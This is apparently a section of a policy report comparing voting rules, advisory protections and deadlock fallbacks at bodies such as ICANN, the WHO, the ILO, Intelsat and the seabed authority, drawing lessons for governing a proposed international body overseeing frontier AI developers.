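The committee gave no reasons for its advice. According to the International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration* (2017), the ruling of a panel that later reviewed the case, about 18 delegates spoke in support of Brazil and Peru, but almost none explained why. Peru's delegate wrongly said that "Amazon" was on the list of protected names, and nobody corrected this at the meeting. Amazon had asked to give the governments background material, but the chair refused.

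ICANN also received two outside opinions. One expert found no evidence that the domain would materially harm the region or its people. Another found that neither Brazil nor Peru had a legal right to the name, though Amazon had no legal right to the domain either. A committee acting for the board still rejected the application in May 2014.

Akram Atallah, an ICANN executive who had attended the meetings, testified that the application would have gone ahead without the governments' advice. He said consensus advice set a bar "too high for the Board to say no". So governments with no vote had stopped an application by one of the world's largest companies. Governments advised on fewer than 20 of more than 1,900 applications, and this restraint may have made the board more willing to defer.

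Amazon won its review in July 2017. The panel found that the board had given the governments' advice "complete deference" when it should have judged for itself whether there was a good public-policy reason to refuse. The board had to explain its decision even though the governments did not have to explain their advice. When the board then asked the governments for their reasons, they replied that they had nothing to add and advised it to keep helping Amazon and the region's eight countries negotiate.

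These countries wanted a committee in which they could object to particular names ending in .amazon. Amazon offered a joint steering committee, but the countries complained that it could only make suggestions. In March 2019 the board gave the two sides four more weeks to agree. They did not, and in May the board accepted Amazon's proposal, as ICANN's *Consideration of Amazon Corporation's Proposal on ACTO Member States Continuing Concerns* (2019) records. Under the proposal, Amazon would block up to 1,500 names of cultural importance to the region and set aside nine for the countries and their joint organisation. ICANN's *amazon Registry Agreement* (2019) is dated 19 December, more than seven and a half years after Amazon applied.

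The advice therefore delayed the domain for years and won the governments some concessions, but not the shared control they wanted. It had the most influence while nobody asked the board to justify its decision. Once the panel did, the advice was of little use to the board because it contained no reasons the board could give in its own explanation.

### What a supermajority to reject advice adds

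ICANN changed its rule on government advice while the Amazon case was still pending. Some members of its community feared that governments might switch from consensus to majority voting, which would have forced the board to negotiate over advice that many governments opposed. CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 11* (2016), by the working group that redesigned ICANN's safeguards, recommended special treatment only for advice to which no government formally objects. Governments would have to give a rationale. The board would need 60% of its votes to reject the advice, and would then have to try in good faith to find a solution both sides could accept.

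Digital Watch's *GAC sessions on the implementation of new bylaws* confirms that the 60% threshold became part of the bylaws. If the talks fail, the board can still go ahead but must explain why.

The 60% threshold was a compromise. Brazil wanted the board to need more than two-thirds, while others thought even the existing rule gave governments too much influence. In return for 60%, governments agreed to have no vote when other ICANN groups challenge a board decision that carries out the governments' own consensus advice.

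Despite the debate, the 60% threshold raised the number of votes needed to reject advice by only one, from nine to ten of the 16 voting directors. A two-thirds threshold would have raised it by two, as CCWG-Accountability noted during the negotiations.

A one-vote difference in the threshold can still matter if the board is divided. Suppose each director independently has a 60% chance of wanting to reject the advice. The board then rejects it 72% of the time if it needs nine votes, 53% if it needs ten and 33% if it needs 11. If each director has a 90% chance, the board rejects it more than 99% of the time under all three rules.

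In March 2011, the board approved .xxx, a domain for pornography, although governments had advised against it. BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one* reports nine votes in favour, three against and four abstentions. Under today's rule, nine votes would be one too few. Some of the four who abstained might have voted yes if the outcome had depended on them, so it is unclear whether the rule would have blocked .xxx.

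The threshold also affects proposals that never come to a vote. In 2023, governments advised ICANN to avoid auctions when a commercial and a noncommercial applicant want the same domain, and suggested alternatives such as drawing lots. The board thought that it would struggle to tell the two kinds of applicant apart and that drawing lots might be illegal. After a community-wide discussion, the two sides agreed to let applicants name a second-choice domain, so that fewer would end up in an auction. In January 2025 the board formally rejected the original advice and adopted the compromise.

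A board letter from ICANN (2025) says the new feature was developed in light of the governments' advice, although a simple count of rejected advice would treat this case as a defeat for them. Governments have also had clearer successes. ICANN's *Issues of Importance* (2026) notes their satisfaction that the board has agreed to a 24-hour deadline for answering urgent requests for data about domain owners, in line with their earlier advice.

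BTW Media points out that influence and agreement are hard to tell apart. If the board never proposes anything governments oppose, it may fear losing the vote, or it may agree with them.

Governments are also unusual advisers because one that loses the argument at ICANN can still pass a law binding the companies that sell domain names in its country. An expert panel protected by the same 60% threshold would have no such power, so the ICANN record probably overstates how much the threshold alone would help the panel.

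### The mpox emergency of 2022

The experts who advise the World Health Organization (WHO) on outbreaks have none of these protections. Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO's director-general alone decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency. He has to seek the views of a committee of experts, but he can overrule it.

On 23 June 2022 such a committee advised against declaring an emergency over mpox, then called monkeypox. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, agreed, according to PAHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022). He reconvened the committee on 21 July, by which time countries had reported 14,533 cases that year. Fifteen of its 16 members took part, but they could not agree. Chronicle.lu's *WHO monkeypox outbreak constitutes global health emergency* (2022) reports that nine members opposed declaring an emergency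 and six supported it. Tedros declared an emergency on 23 July.

If the committee had decided by majority, it would not have declared an emergency. A consensus rule would have had the same result, because the default was not to declare one. Tedros had the same evidence as the committee, so the emergency was declared because he had the power to decide alone.

EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* (2022), a repost of a news story, says that no director-general had previously declared an emergency without the expert panel's endorsement since the system began in 2005. The panel's advice was not binding, but it had therefore carried considerable weight for 17 years. The director-general declared the monkeypox emergency without the panel's endorsement when the experts were divided. The WHO has no formal rule that gives divided advice less weight, but the pattern resembles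 ICANN's, where advice gets special treatment only if no government objects to it.

The members who opposed the declaration may also have had some influence on the recommendations that followed it. They had argued that declaring an emergency could stigmatise gay and bisexual men, who made up most of the known cases, and that targeted measures might be enough. The committee commented on draft recommendations in case Tedros declared an emergency. In the final version, WHO (2022) told countries to avoid stigmatising any group and to work closely with the affected communities. But the WHO secretariat had written the draft and might have included these points anyway.

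The WHO published both sides' arguments along with the decision, so readers could see that the experts disagreed about the benefits of a declaration and about how severe the disease was. This made Tedros's choice easier to criticise, but probably also easier to accept, since he had not hidden the opposition.

It is less clear whether he was right to declare the emergency. Cases had fallen sharply by the time the WHO ended it in May 2023, but vaccination and changes in behaviour might have brought them down without a declaration. Some countries had seen early signs of a decline before he declared it.

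An AI agency could copy this arrangement, but it would need more safeguards. The WHO's recommendations do not bind countries, so a government that thought Tedros was wrong could ignore them. Because a developer could not ignore an order to withdraw a model, an official who ordered a halt against the advice of most experts would need to give fuller reasons than Tedros did, and the developer would need somewhere to appeal.

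The committee's members also had no product to sell. Before the July meeting, a WHO ethics officer asked each of them about conflicts of interest and found none. Every developer that advises on its own model has a conflict of interest, so the WHO's experience is better evidence about independent experts as advisers than about companies.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board can issue binding orders to remove or restore a post. It can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta may refuse as long as it responds publicly.

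The board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). By its own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos are members of the board and want AI companies to set up similar boards, though they concede that theirs is "far from perfect".

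The 75% figure is difficult to interpret because it includes recommendations that Meta adopted only in part, and it gives a request for clearer wording the same weight as a request to change how Meta treats a whole category of speech. The board also chooses what to recommend, and members who want to be effective have a reason to propose things that Meta is likely to accept. A board that made bolder recommendations might influence Meta more, even if Meta adopted a smaller share of them.

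Meta can also make large decisions without consulting its Oversight Board, as it did in January 2025 when it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily. Unless a charter lists the decisions that require consultation, a company can accept most of the advice it receives and still not consult its advisers on its most important choices.

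The Oversight Board's power to bind Meta is real but narrow. Meta can accept losing a ruling about one post because a single post matters very little to it. A developer would be much less likely to accept a binding order to withdraw a frontier model. It might agree to binding decisions on smaller questions, such as whether an evaluator had enough access or whether the company followed its own published test procedure. Such decisions could still be useful, since a finding that a company broke its own procedure would be awkward to explain to customers and legislators.

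Yoshino and Lemos think an oversight board needs money that the company cannot take back, and members with fixed terms whom the company can remove only for cause. They also think the board should control its own membership and publish its reasons. They contrast this with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees hold a majority on the company's board of directors. The trust formally has far more power than Meta's Oversight Board, but in July its governing agreement was not public, its trustees served one-year terms, and shareholders could still override it under powers that outsiders poorly understood. Outsiders can count how often Meta follows its board's advice, but they had no comparable way to tell whether the trust had ever changed a decision at Anthropic.

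### Employers' votes at the International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency that sets labour standards, has given employers votes since 1919. Its Governing Body has 56 regular members, with 28 representing governments, 14 employers and 14 workers. At its annual conference, each country has two government delegates, one employer and one worker, who vote individually. A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast to be adopted, and it binds the countries that ratify it.

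Employers hold a quarter of the votes, so to block a convention they need roughly another twelfth of the total from governments or workers. Workers have as many votes as employers and usually the opposite interest, so a company-friendly proposal needs substantial government support.

Under these rules, the ILO has adopted 192 conventions and 209 recommendations, so giving employers votes has clearly not prevented it from setting standards. The number is weaker evidence of how strict those standards are, and employers who lose a vote at the ILO can still lobby their own governments not to ratify a convention.

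The employers did more damage by refusing to cooperate. The dispute concerned Convention No. 87 of 1948, which protects the freedom to form and join unions but does not mention strikes. Over several decades, a committee of independent experts that reviews countries' compliance concluded that the convention protects a right to strike. From 1989, employers challenged both this conclusion and the experts' authority to interpret the convention.

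Each year another committee, made up of governments, employers and workers, publicly examines some of the countries that the experts have criticised. It needs an agreed list of cases to do this. In 2012 the employers refused to discuss any case that involved Convention No. 87 or a right to strike, and they and the workers could not agree on a list. The committee therefore examined no cases that year, according to the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026). Governments accused of breaking conventions on other subjects also escaped questioning.

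The employers lacked the votes to win the argument, but the list depended on their agreement, which gave them an unofficial veto over the agenda and let them stop the work. The committee later resumed its work but avoided mentioning the right to strike in its conclusions on individual countries. This was a lasting concession to the employers, although the text of the convention did not change.

Under the ILO's constitution, disputes over the meaning of a convention go to the International Court of Justice, so members had a way to resolve theirs from the beginning, but they took 11 years to use it. In July 2023, the leader of the workers' group formally asked for a referral, and in November the Governing Body voted for one. If all 14 employers opposed it and everyone voted, the workers would have needed the votes of at least 15 of the 28 governments.

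One participant in the case argued that the court should not answer, because doing so would settle a dispute between employers and workers without their consent. The judges rejected this, noting that the members had made sustained efforts to resolve the matter in other ways and that the constitution did not require them to finish any internal procedure first.

On 21 May 2026 the court decided by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike. It relied mainly on the convention's text and purpose, and found support in the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies. The employers were right that the court could interpret the convention, but the court rejected their reading of it.

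The court's opinion did not define the exact scope of the right to strike, as UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026) notes. The workers' original request also asked whether the experts could specify limits and conditions for strikes, but the Governing Body removed that question before the vote. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) calls the opinion a turning point but probably not the end of the discussion. Employers can now argue about which strikes the convention protects and who decides that.

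An AI body could end up in the same position if its voting developers had to agree on which models to examine. A developer that disliked one test could hold up the review of every model, including its competitors'. The charter could prevent this by letting a majority set the agenda, or by requiring evaluators to examine every model above a fixed threshold.

The ILO's workers' group would be harder to copy in an oversight body for frontier AI. It is organised, has as many votes as the employers, and has its own experts and a strong reason to read every draft. People whom a frontier model might harm have no equivalent organisation. Without one, governments would have to oppose the developers alone, and some would be eager to protect their national companies.

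### FINRA and the agency above it

FINRA, the industry-funded body that Hassabis took as his model, comes closest to a regulator run by the companies it regulates. It writes rules for US securities brokers, inspects them and punishes those who break the rules. Small, medium-sized and large firms elect some of its governors, but industry governors are a minority on the board.

Two features limit what the industry can do with its seats. Brokers that deal with the public generally must belong to FINRA by law, so a firm that loses a vote can't avoid the resulting rule by leaving. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must also approve most of FINRA's rule changes and can overturn its penalties.

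The evidence on how strict FINRA is is mixed. Critics often cite Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme and had once served on the board of FINRA's predecessor. Its examiners inspected his brokerage firm without discovering the fraud, which was in his investment advisory business, where FINRA had no authority. The SEC did have authority over that business, and it also missed the fraud despite several detailed warnings. Since the SEC has no industry members, the case is weak evidence of capture through industry seats.

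Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a board's composition can guarantee its independence, so they would divide its work among separate institutions. Madoff's case fits this view fairly well, because a different mix of governors would not have given the examiners more authority over his advisory business.

The courts may also limit how much a private body can decide. In November 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought it probably unconstitutional for a private organisation to put a company out of business without prior government review. An AI standards body that could keep a model off the US market would be open to the same challenge. Congress could address this by having a public agency review any such decision before it took effect, but the agency would then have the final say,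 and votes on the private board would matter less.

In both the ILO and FINRA, industry has a minority of the votes and a public authority can settle the most serious disputes. Neither therefore shows what would happen if companies had a majority or if nobody could overrule them. Both conditions would hold in SAFA as its founders have described it so far.

### Whose advice needs protection

An AI charter could borrow ICANN's supermajority rule, but its founders would have to decide whose advice the rule should protect. Suppose the three developers in the nine-member body described earlier only advise. They unanimously oppose an order to stop a release, and the other six members vote on it independently.

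| Votes needed to act against the developers' advice | Each member 90% likely to favour the order | Each member 70% likely, after hearing the developers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | 98% | 74% |
| 5 of 6 | 89% | 42% |
| 6 of 6 | 53% | 12% |

If acting against the advice takes all six votes, the order passes 53% of the time when the developers have persuaded no members. It passed equally often when the developers had votes and the order needed six of nine. A strong enough supermajority requirement therefore gives developers back the influence they lost with their votes. If they also persuade some members, the order rarely passes.

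Developers hardly need this protection, because an agency depends on their models and staff under any charter. Like the employers in 2012, they could stop the work by withholding something the agency needs. Independent experts have much less leverage, so if a charter makes any advice hard to reject, it should probably be theirs.

For example, the body might need five votes out of six to release a model that all its independent evaluators consider dangerous, but only four otherwise. The written answer suggested earlier would not be enough; the evaluators would also have to explain their objection. At ICANN, the governments gave advice without reasons, and the board accepted it without finding any reasons itself.

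Requiring unanimity among evaluators would also let a developer remove the protection by winning over just one of them. The WHO's committee split nine to six, and a split like that is useful information for the person deciding. A charter could let a large majority of evaluators trigger the higher threshold and require them to publish the dissent.

When the reasons are too dangerous to publish in full, Nguyen and colleagues suggest dividing the findings into public ratings, confidential details for the developer, and classified information about the most dangerous capabilities. The public could then see that officials had overruled the evaluators' objections, and a court or a legislative committee with security clearance could check the reasons.

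## Do fallback powers break a deadlock or break up the body?

Supporters of fallback powers expect members to settle sooner when they know what will happen if they don't. Critics expect that the losers will ignore the result or leave, and that the member who holds the power will stop bargaining. Some WTO members improvised their own appeals system after a deadlock had set in, but the founders of three other international arrangements wrote fallbacks into their rules in advance. At Intelsat, a satellite organisation, some decisions needed fewer votes after 60 days. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions could return after 30 days. At the International Seabed Authority, a company can apply to mine the ocean floor if members have not finished the mining regulations within two years.

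### Intelsat's 60-day rule

Intelsat began in August 1964 as a joint venture in which each government could hold its own share or appoint a public or private organisation to hold it. The United States appointed the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company that Congress had provided for in 1962. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), telecommunications carriers owned half of COMSAT's shares and the public owned the rest, while the president appointed three of its 15 directors. COMSAT held most of the votes in Intelsat and also managed the satellites, work that the other members helped pay for.

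Members had votes in proportion to their share of the costs, which negotiators based on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic. *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965) lists the founders' shares. The United States had 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Canada had 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2%. Twelve smaller European members shared the remaining 9.9%.

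Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), members first tried to agree unanimously. If they failed, a simple majority was enough for ordinary decisions, so COMSAT, with 61 of the 100 votes, could pass those alone. Decisions on 14 listed matters needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, or 73.5 in total. The other members had only 39 votes between them, so none of these could pass without COMSAT.

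COMSAT needed the support of at least one European member to pass these decisions. Even with the 8.5 votes of its allies Canada, Australia and Japan, it was four votes short. Britain, France or West Germany could supply those four alone, and Italy and Switzerland could do so together.

After 60 days without a decision, the extra votes needed on some matters fell from 12.5 to 8.5, the combined votes of Canada, Australia and Japan.

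| | Votes COMSAT needs from others | Votes of Canada, Australia and Japan | Votes needed to block COMSAT | Votes of all European members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 12.5 | 8.5 | More than 26.5 | 30.5 |
| After 60 days | 8.5 | 8.5 | More than 30.5 | 30.5 |

The Europeans could hold up a decision for two months by voting together. After that, they needed at least one ally from outside Europe to keep blocking it. This gave the three potential allies a lot of power. If Europe was united, COMSAT needed all three of them, so even Japan could stop a decision with its two votes. Forethought reports that the United States had insisted on including these countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans.

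The Europeans could not stop a decision by staying away, because a meeting needed only the largest member and other members with a combined 8.5 votes. COMSAT, Canada, Australia and Japan could therefore meet without them.

The 60-day rule covered the choice of satellites, budget categories, contracts and launches, and only for the early satellites and basic global coverage. It did not cover the terms for new members, the charges for using satellites or COMSAT's pay as manager. COMSAT still needed 12.5 votes from others on those matters, however long the dispute lasted. The fallback helped the members get satellites built without letting COMSAT and a few allies set COMSAT's pay.

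Because the rule used fixed numbers, its effect could change as the membership grew, without any amendment. Newcomers could take up to 17% of the votes, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. At that limit the United States would still have about 50.6%, enough for ordinary decisions. But Canada, Australia and Japan together would have only about 7.1%, too little for the fallback without another ally. Europe's protection during the first 60 days could also disappear. Once newcomers from outside Europe had about 4.4% of the votes, COMSAT could get the 12.5 points it needed from other members without any European support, if those newcomers and the three older allies all agreed.

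It is hard to say how often the fallback mattered. Forethought finds that members made most decisions unanimously, but gives no count of disputes that lasted 60 days. Unanimity could mean that the Europeans settled early because they knew they could lose later, or that they saw little point in opposing the country with the technology. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they couldn't.

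The rule did not drive members away, even though they could leave on three months' notice if they paid their debts. Intelsat grew from 11 member countries in 1964 to 65 in 1969, according to *Intelsat Conference Public Relations, 1969* (1969). It launched its first satellite in 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969, about two years later than planned. This is decent evidence that members will tolerate a fallback that favours the strongest of them, at least when they have no better alternative.

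The Europeans also knew the arrangement was temporary, because the 1964 agreement required a conference on permanent rules. They expected to be in a stronger bargaining position by then. In October 1967 the United States proposed requiring two-thirds of the votes for all substantive decisions and capping any member's share at 50%, according to the US government's *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*. The United States expected to have more than a third of the votes for several years, so it would have kept its veto.

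European governments replied that no single country, and no group of two or three large ones, should be able to impose or block a decision. By November 1968, *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an internal US government paper, had concluded that the United States could not get a permanent veto. It discussed what to ask for in return for giving up the veto, such as a guarantee that COMSAT would remain manager for some years. It also noted that a rule that no two members could block a decision together would do the United States little harm, because the country could almost always find two or more allies.

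The talks moved slowly until May 1970, when Japan and Australia put together a package of compromises. A participant interviewed for the COMSAT History Project called this a major breakthrough, and described the early Intelsat as "very much a creature of the United States". Japan and Australia were among the countries whose votes the Americans could have used to outvote Europe, and they helped to end that arrangement.

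The agreement establishing INTELSAT (1971) set permanent rules with no 60-day wait. The board still tried for unanimity. If that failed, a substantive decision could pass with two-thirds of the votes, as long as at least four governors supported it. It could also pass if all but three governors supported it, however few votes they had. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes.

With 40% of the vote, the United States could block a two-thirds majority by itself, but it needed three other governors to block a majority of all but three, so any 17 governors on a board of 20 could outvote it. The 1964 fallback had let the largest member overcome the others' resistance after a delay, but its replacement let the others outvote the largest member immediately.

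These rules took effect in 1973, and Intelsat lasted as an intergovernmental organisation until 2001. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables helped persuade its richer members to privatise it. SpaceNews reported that shortly before the privatisation, while Congress was considering a law on it, Intelsat's board took steps to call an emergency meeting of its 143 members and warned that the United States could be expelled. The United States had lost its automatic veto nearly three decades earlier, but it could still put pressure on Intelsat through its own laws.

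### How the snapback on Iran worked

In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Western governments worried that once the UN's sanctions were lifted, Russia or China could veto their return even if Iran broke the deal.

Resolution 2231, which the Security Council passed in July 2015, dealt with this by changing what the Council would vote on. Any country in the deal could tell the Council that another had significantly failed to carry out its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one, the Council's president had to. If the Council did not pass it, six earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force.

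Britain, France or the United States could therefore make the complaint and then veto the resolution needed to keep the sanctions relief in place. Russia could veto an ordinary sanctions resolution, but its veto could not protect the relief, because blocking this one would bring the sanctions back.

The arrangement made it safer for the Western governments to lift sanctions. But restoring them could end the deal that the arrangement was meant to protect, because Iran stated in the deal that it would treat their return as grounds to stop keeping some or all of its commitments.

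The power would also expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal came into effect, unless someone used it first.

### The failed attempt of 2020 and the return of sanctions in 2025

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. In August 2020 his administration tried to use the snapback to restore UN sanctions, arguing that Security Council Resolution 2231 still listed the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disputed this, including Britain and France, and successive Council presidents declined to act on the complaint. The United States announced in September that the sanctions were back, but almost no other government agreed, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

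The resolution set out the voting procedure in detail but did not settle whether a country that had left the deal could still use the procedure. The United States could block any resolution to continue the relief, but this didn't help much because most of the Council thought the 30 days had never begun.

By 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, far above the deal's limit of 3.67% and close to the level used in weapons. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors. Britain, France and Germany offered to support extending the October deadline by up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

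The three European governments made their complaint on 28 August. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA announced an agreement in Cairo on how the agency's inspections could resume. Iran had acted under pressure, as supporters of a fallback would predict, but the Europeans did not think it had met their conditions.

On 19 September only Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted in the Council to continue the relief. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal for six months also got four votes. Both resolutions needed nine votes, so they would have failed even if no country had a veto. The sanctions returned on schedule at midnight GMT, at the start of 28 September.

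Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the Europeans had failed to keep their own commitments and had not properly followed the deal's dispute procedure. On 18 October they joined Iran in telling the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the Council's business under the deal was over. The European Union had already restored its own sanctions in late September.

Enforcement therefore depended on which governments recognised the vote. The restored measures included an arms embargo, but two of Iran's most likely suppliers denied that it existed. The old sanctions system had also relied on a committee of Council members and a panel of experts. Russia and China opposed reviving these bodies, and neither body was operating normally at the end of 2025. The snapback got around Russia's veto over the sanctions but left room to obstruct their monitoring.

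In November the IAEA's board demanded more information from Iran about its uranium and the bombed sites. Iran responded by ending the Cairo agreement. The Security Council met on the subject in December, though Russia and China objected to holding the meeting.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, five months after the sanctions returned. Both countries had already bombed Iran before the Europeans complained, so the snapback alone does not explain the war. But the Europeans had few things to bargain with, and they lost one of them, the threat of sanctions, when the sanctions returned in September. Without a new deal, they could offer only to help lift the sanctions, which would take another Council resolution that any permanent member could veto.

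The expiry date probably also made a settlement harder. Suppose a government can restore a ban on a class of AI models. The ban is worth 4 to the government, and a negotiated settlement would be worth 10. If the power to restore the ban lapses this month, the government must either use it now or risk ending up with neither the ban nor a settlement, so waiting is worthwhile only if the talks have more than a 40% chance of success. If the power does not lapse, the government can wait for the talks and restore the ban if they fail, and its only loss is from the delay.

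A permanent snapback would have let a single country end Iran's sanctions relief at any time, so Iran might have demanded more in return or refused the deal.

### Who can block a decision at the seabed authority

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Its members under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea number about 170, but do not include the United States. President Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982, mainly because of its rules on seabed mining. A 1994 agreement changed those rules, partly to satisfy the United States. President Clinton signed the agreement and asked the Senate to approve it together with the convention, but the Senate has never voted on either.

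Forethought's rough survey suggests that the authority failed to bring in the United States because it would not accept weighted voting. This is probably only part of the explanation. The 1994 agreement reserves a Council seat for the United States if it joins, and the chamber voting described earlier would give that seat unusual influence. American opponents have also objected to royalty payments and to giving an international body authority over US companies.

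The Council has 36 members. Four are large consumers or importers of the minerals, four are leading investors in seabed mining and four are exporters. Each of these groups forms a voting chamber, and the developing countries elected to the other seats form a fourth.

Most substantive decisions need two-thirds of the votes, so 13 members can block one if all 36 vote. Three members of the same four-member chamber can also block one.

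Applications for mining or exploration contracts follow a different rule. An expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission, examines each one. If the commission recommends approval, the Council can reject the application only with two-thirds of the votes and a majority in every chamber. If the Council makes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the application counts as approved.

Suppose the commission recommends a contract and only two Council members support it, both in the importers' chamber. The other 34 vote to reject it. That is far more than two-thirds of the votes, but it includes only two of the four votes in the importers' chamber, which is not a majority, so the contract is approved.

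Without a recommendation from the commission, the Council can still approve the application, but under its usual rule for substantive decisions, which requires two-thirds support. The same contract, with its two supporters, would then fail. The commission can decide by simple majority, so a few experts' votes may determine whether a contract needs two supporters on the Council or 24.

The supermajority suggested earlier for an AI body would make its evaluators' warnings harder to overrule, whereas the seabed rule makes the experts' approval harder to overrule. If an AI body copied the seabed rule, two governments or developers in one chamber could stop it from rejecting a release that everyone else had come to oppose.

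### Nauru and the two-year rule

The authority has approved about 30 exploration contracts, but commercial mining needs regulations on matters such as environmental protection and payments. The Council must adopt them by consensus, so the 1994 agreement includes a fallback. A country whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council to finish the regulations within two years. If the deadline passes while an application is pending, the Council must "consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's plan, using the convention's general principles and any rules it has adopted provisionally.

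Nauru, a Pacific island country of about 12,000 people, made such a request in June 2021. It was sponsoring Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company (TMC). The company wanted to collect lumps of rock containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese from the seabed between Hawaii and Mexico. The two years began on 9 July 2021.

Members negotiated more intensively after the request, but the deadline passed on 9 July 2023 without regulations. They also disagreed about what the fallback required. Some read it as an order to approve an application provisionally. Others thought the duty to "consider" an application must include a right to reject it, especially if the environmental evidence was poor. It was also unclear how the clause fitted with the commission's role in reviewing applications.

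In March 2023 the Council said that commercial mining should not take place without regulations. That July it set a new target of 2025 for adopting them, but it did not amend the two-year rule or decide how it would treat applications in the meantime. A company could therefore still apply, but could not know whether it would get a contract.

The effect on bargaining was mixed. Countries that opposed mining had a reason to negotiate strict regulations, because blocking them might let mining begin with hardly any rules. But a country that wanted mining soon could wait for the deadline instead of agreeing to stricter rules. Dozens of governments came to support a ban, a moratorium or a precautionary pause. Because the regulations required consensus, any one of these governments on the Council could block them.

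### The mining company that turned to Washington

TMC planned to file its application with the authority in June 2025. That March, while the Council was meeting in Jamaica, the company announced that it would seek permission from the United States instead. A 1980 US law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine in international waters. On 24 April President Trump ordered officials to speed up such licences. Five days later TMC's American subsidiary applied to mine about 25,000 square kilometres.

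The authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said that mining outside the authority would violate international law. The United States replied, in effect, that it was not bound by a convention it had never joined. In July 2025 the Council ended another session without adopting the regulations and asked its legal and technical experts to examine whether existing contractors were meeting their obligations.

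In January 2026 NOAA combined its separate reviews for exploration licences and commercial permits. TMC then submitted a new application covering about 65,000 square kilometres. More than four years after Nauru's request, the authority's members still disagreed about the regulations, and the company was seeking a larger mining area from a country outside the authority.

TMC left the authority's process because the United States offered it an alternative, not as a direct result of the two-year rule. It might have left earlier if Washington had been as willing then. But the rule had not given the company a dependable result, because TMC had waited through one deadline only to face more disagreement about what came next.

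The authority still has some influence because its members have promised not to recognise mining claims made outside the convention. TMC has tested processing its minerals at a plant in Japan, which is a member. If Japan and other members refused to process or buy what TMC mined under an American permit, the permit would be worth less. If they accepted the minerals, other companies would have good reason to seek American permits too.

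For an AI body, the closest parallel would be a developer that could not get approval and took its model to a government outside the body. Model weights are files, so they are easier to move than a data centre. The developer could give them to a foreign partner or, if its home government stayed outside the body, release the model from home. The body would then depend on its members to keep the model out of their own markets, which would achieve little once anyone could download it.

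### Speed, use and the right to walk away

| | Intelsat, 1964–1973 | Iran snapback, 2015–2025 | Seabed authority, since 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the fallback | 60 days | 30 days | Two years |
| Was it used? | Possibly; members made most decisions unanimously | Yes, in 2025, after a failed American attempt in 2020 | Nauru started the clock in 2021, but TMC turned to the US before seeking a mining contract |
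| What happened to the dispute? | Members built the satellites and replaced the voting rules | Sanctions returned, but Russia and China did not recognise them | Members missed the deadline and kept negotiating |
| What happened to the members? | The number of countries rose from 11 to 65 | The US had left the deal in 2018; Iran declared it over in 2025 | Members stayed, but the US remained outside |

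A short delay was not enough to make a fallback effective. The sanctions on Iran returned on time, but governments then had to enforce them. At Intelsat, COMSAT needed much less cooperation from the members it outvoted. Once a contract had enough votes, COMSAT could pay the contractor and launch the satellite without needing anything from France beyond its share of the money. A stop order against a developer in a government's own territory would be closer to Intelsat's case, and a worldwide ban would be closer to Iran's. Even the expiring rules proposed for AI chips would work only if members left the hardware controls in place.

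The losing side's alternatives seem to have mattered more than the length of the wait. European countries had no satellite network of their own. Iran had powerful partners that rejected the sanctions, and TMC had the offer of an American permit. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and they involved very different matters. Still, it would be risky to assume that a frontier developer or a government with its own frontier models will behave as the Europeans did in 1964.

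Intelsat's fallback was also limited to decisions that the members already agreed had to be made. They all wanted a satellite network, even if they disagreed about who should build which parts. At the seabed authority, some members want mining to start and others want it never to start, so a fallback that allows mining settles the main dispute in favour of one side. An AI body may face both kinds of dispute. A power to choose between two evaluation methods after 60 days of argument would resemble Intelsat's. A power to permit the training of superintelligence after 60 days would give some members what others had joined the body to prevent.
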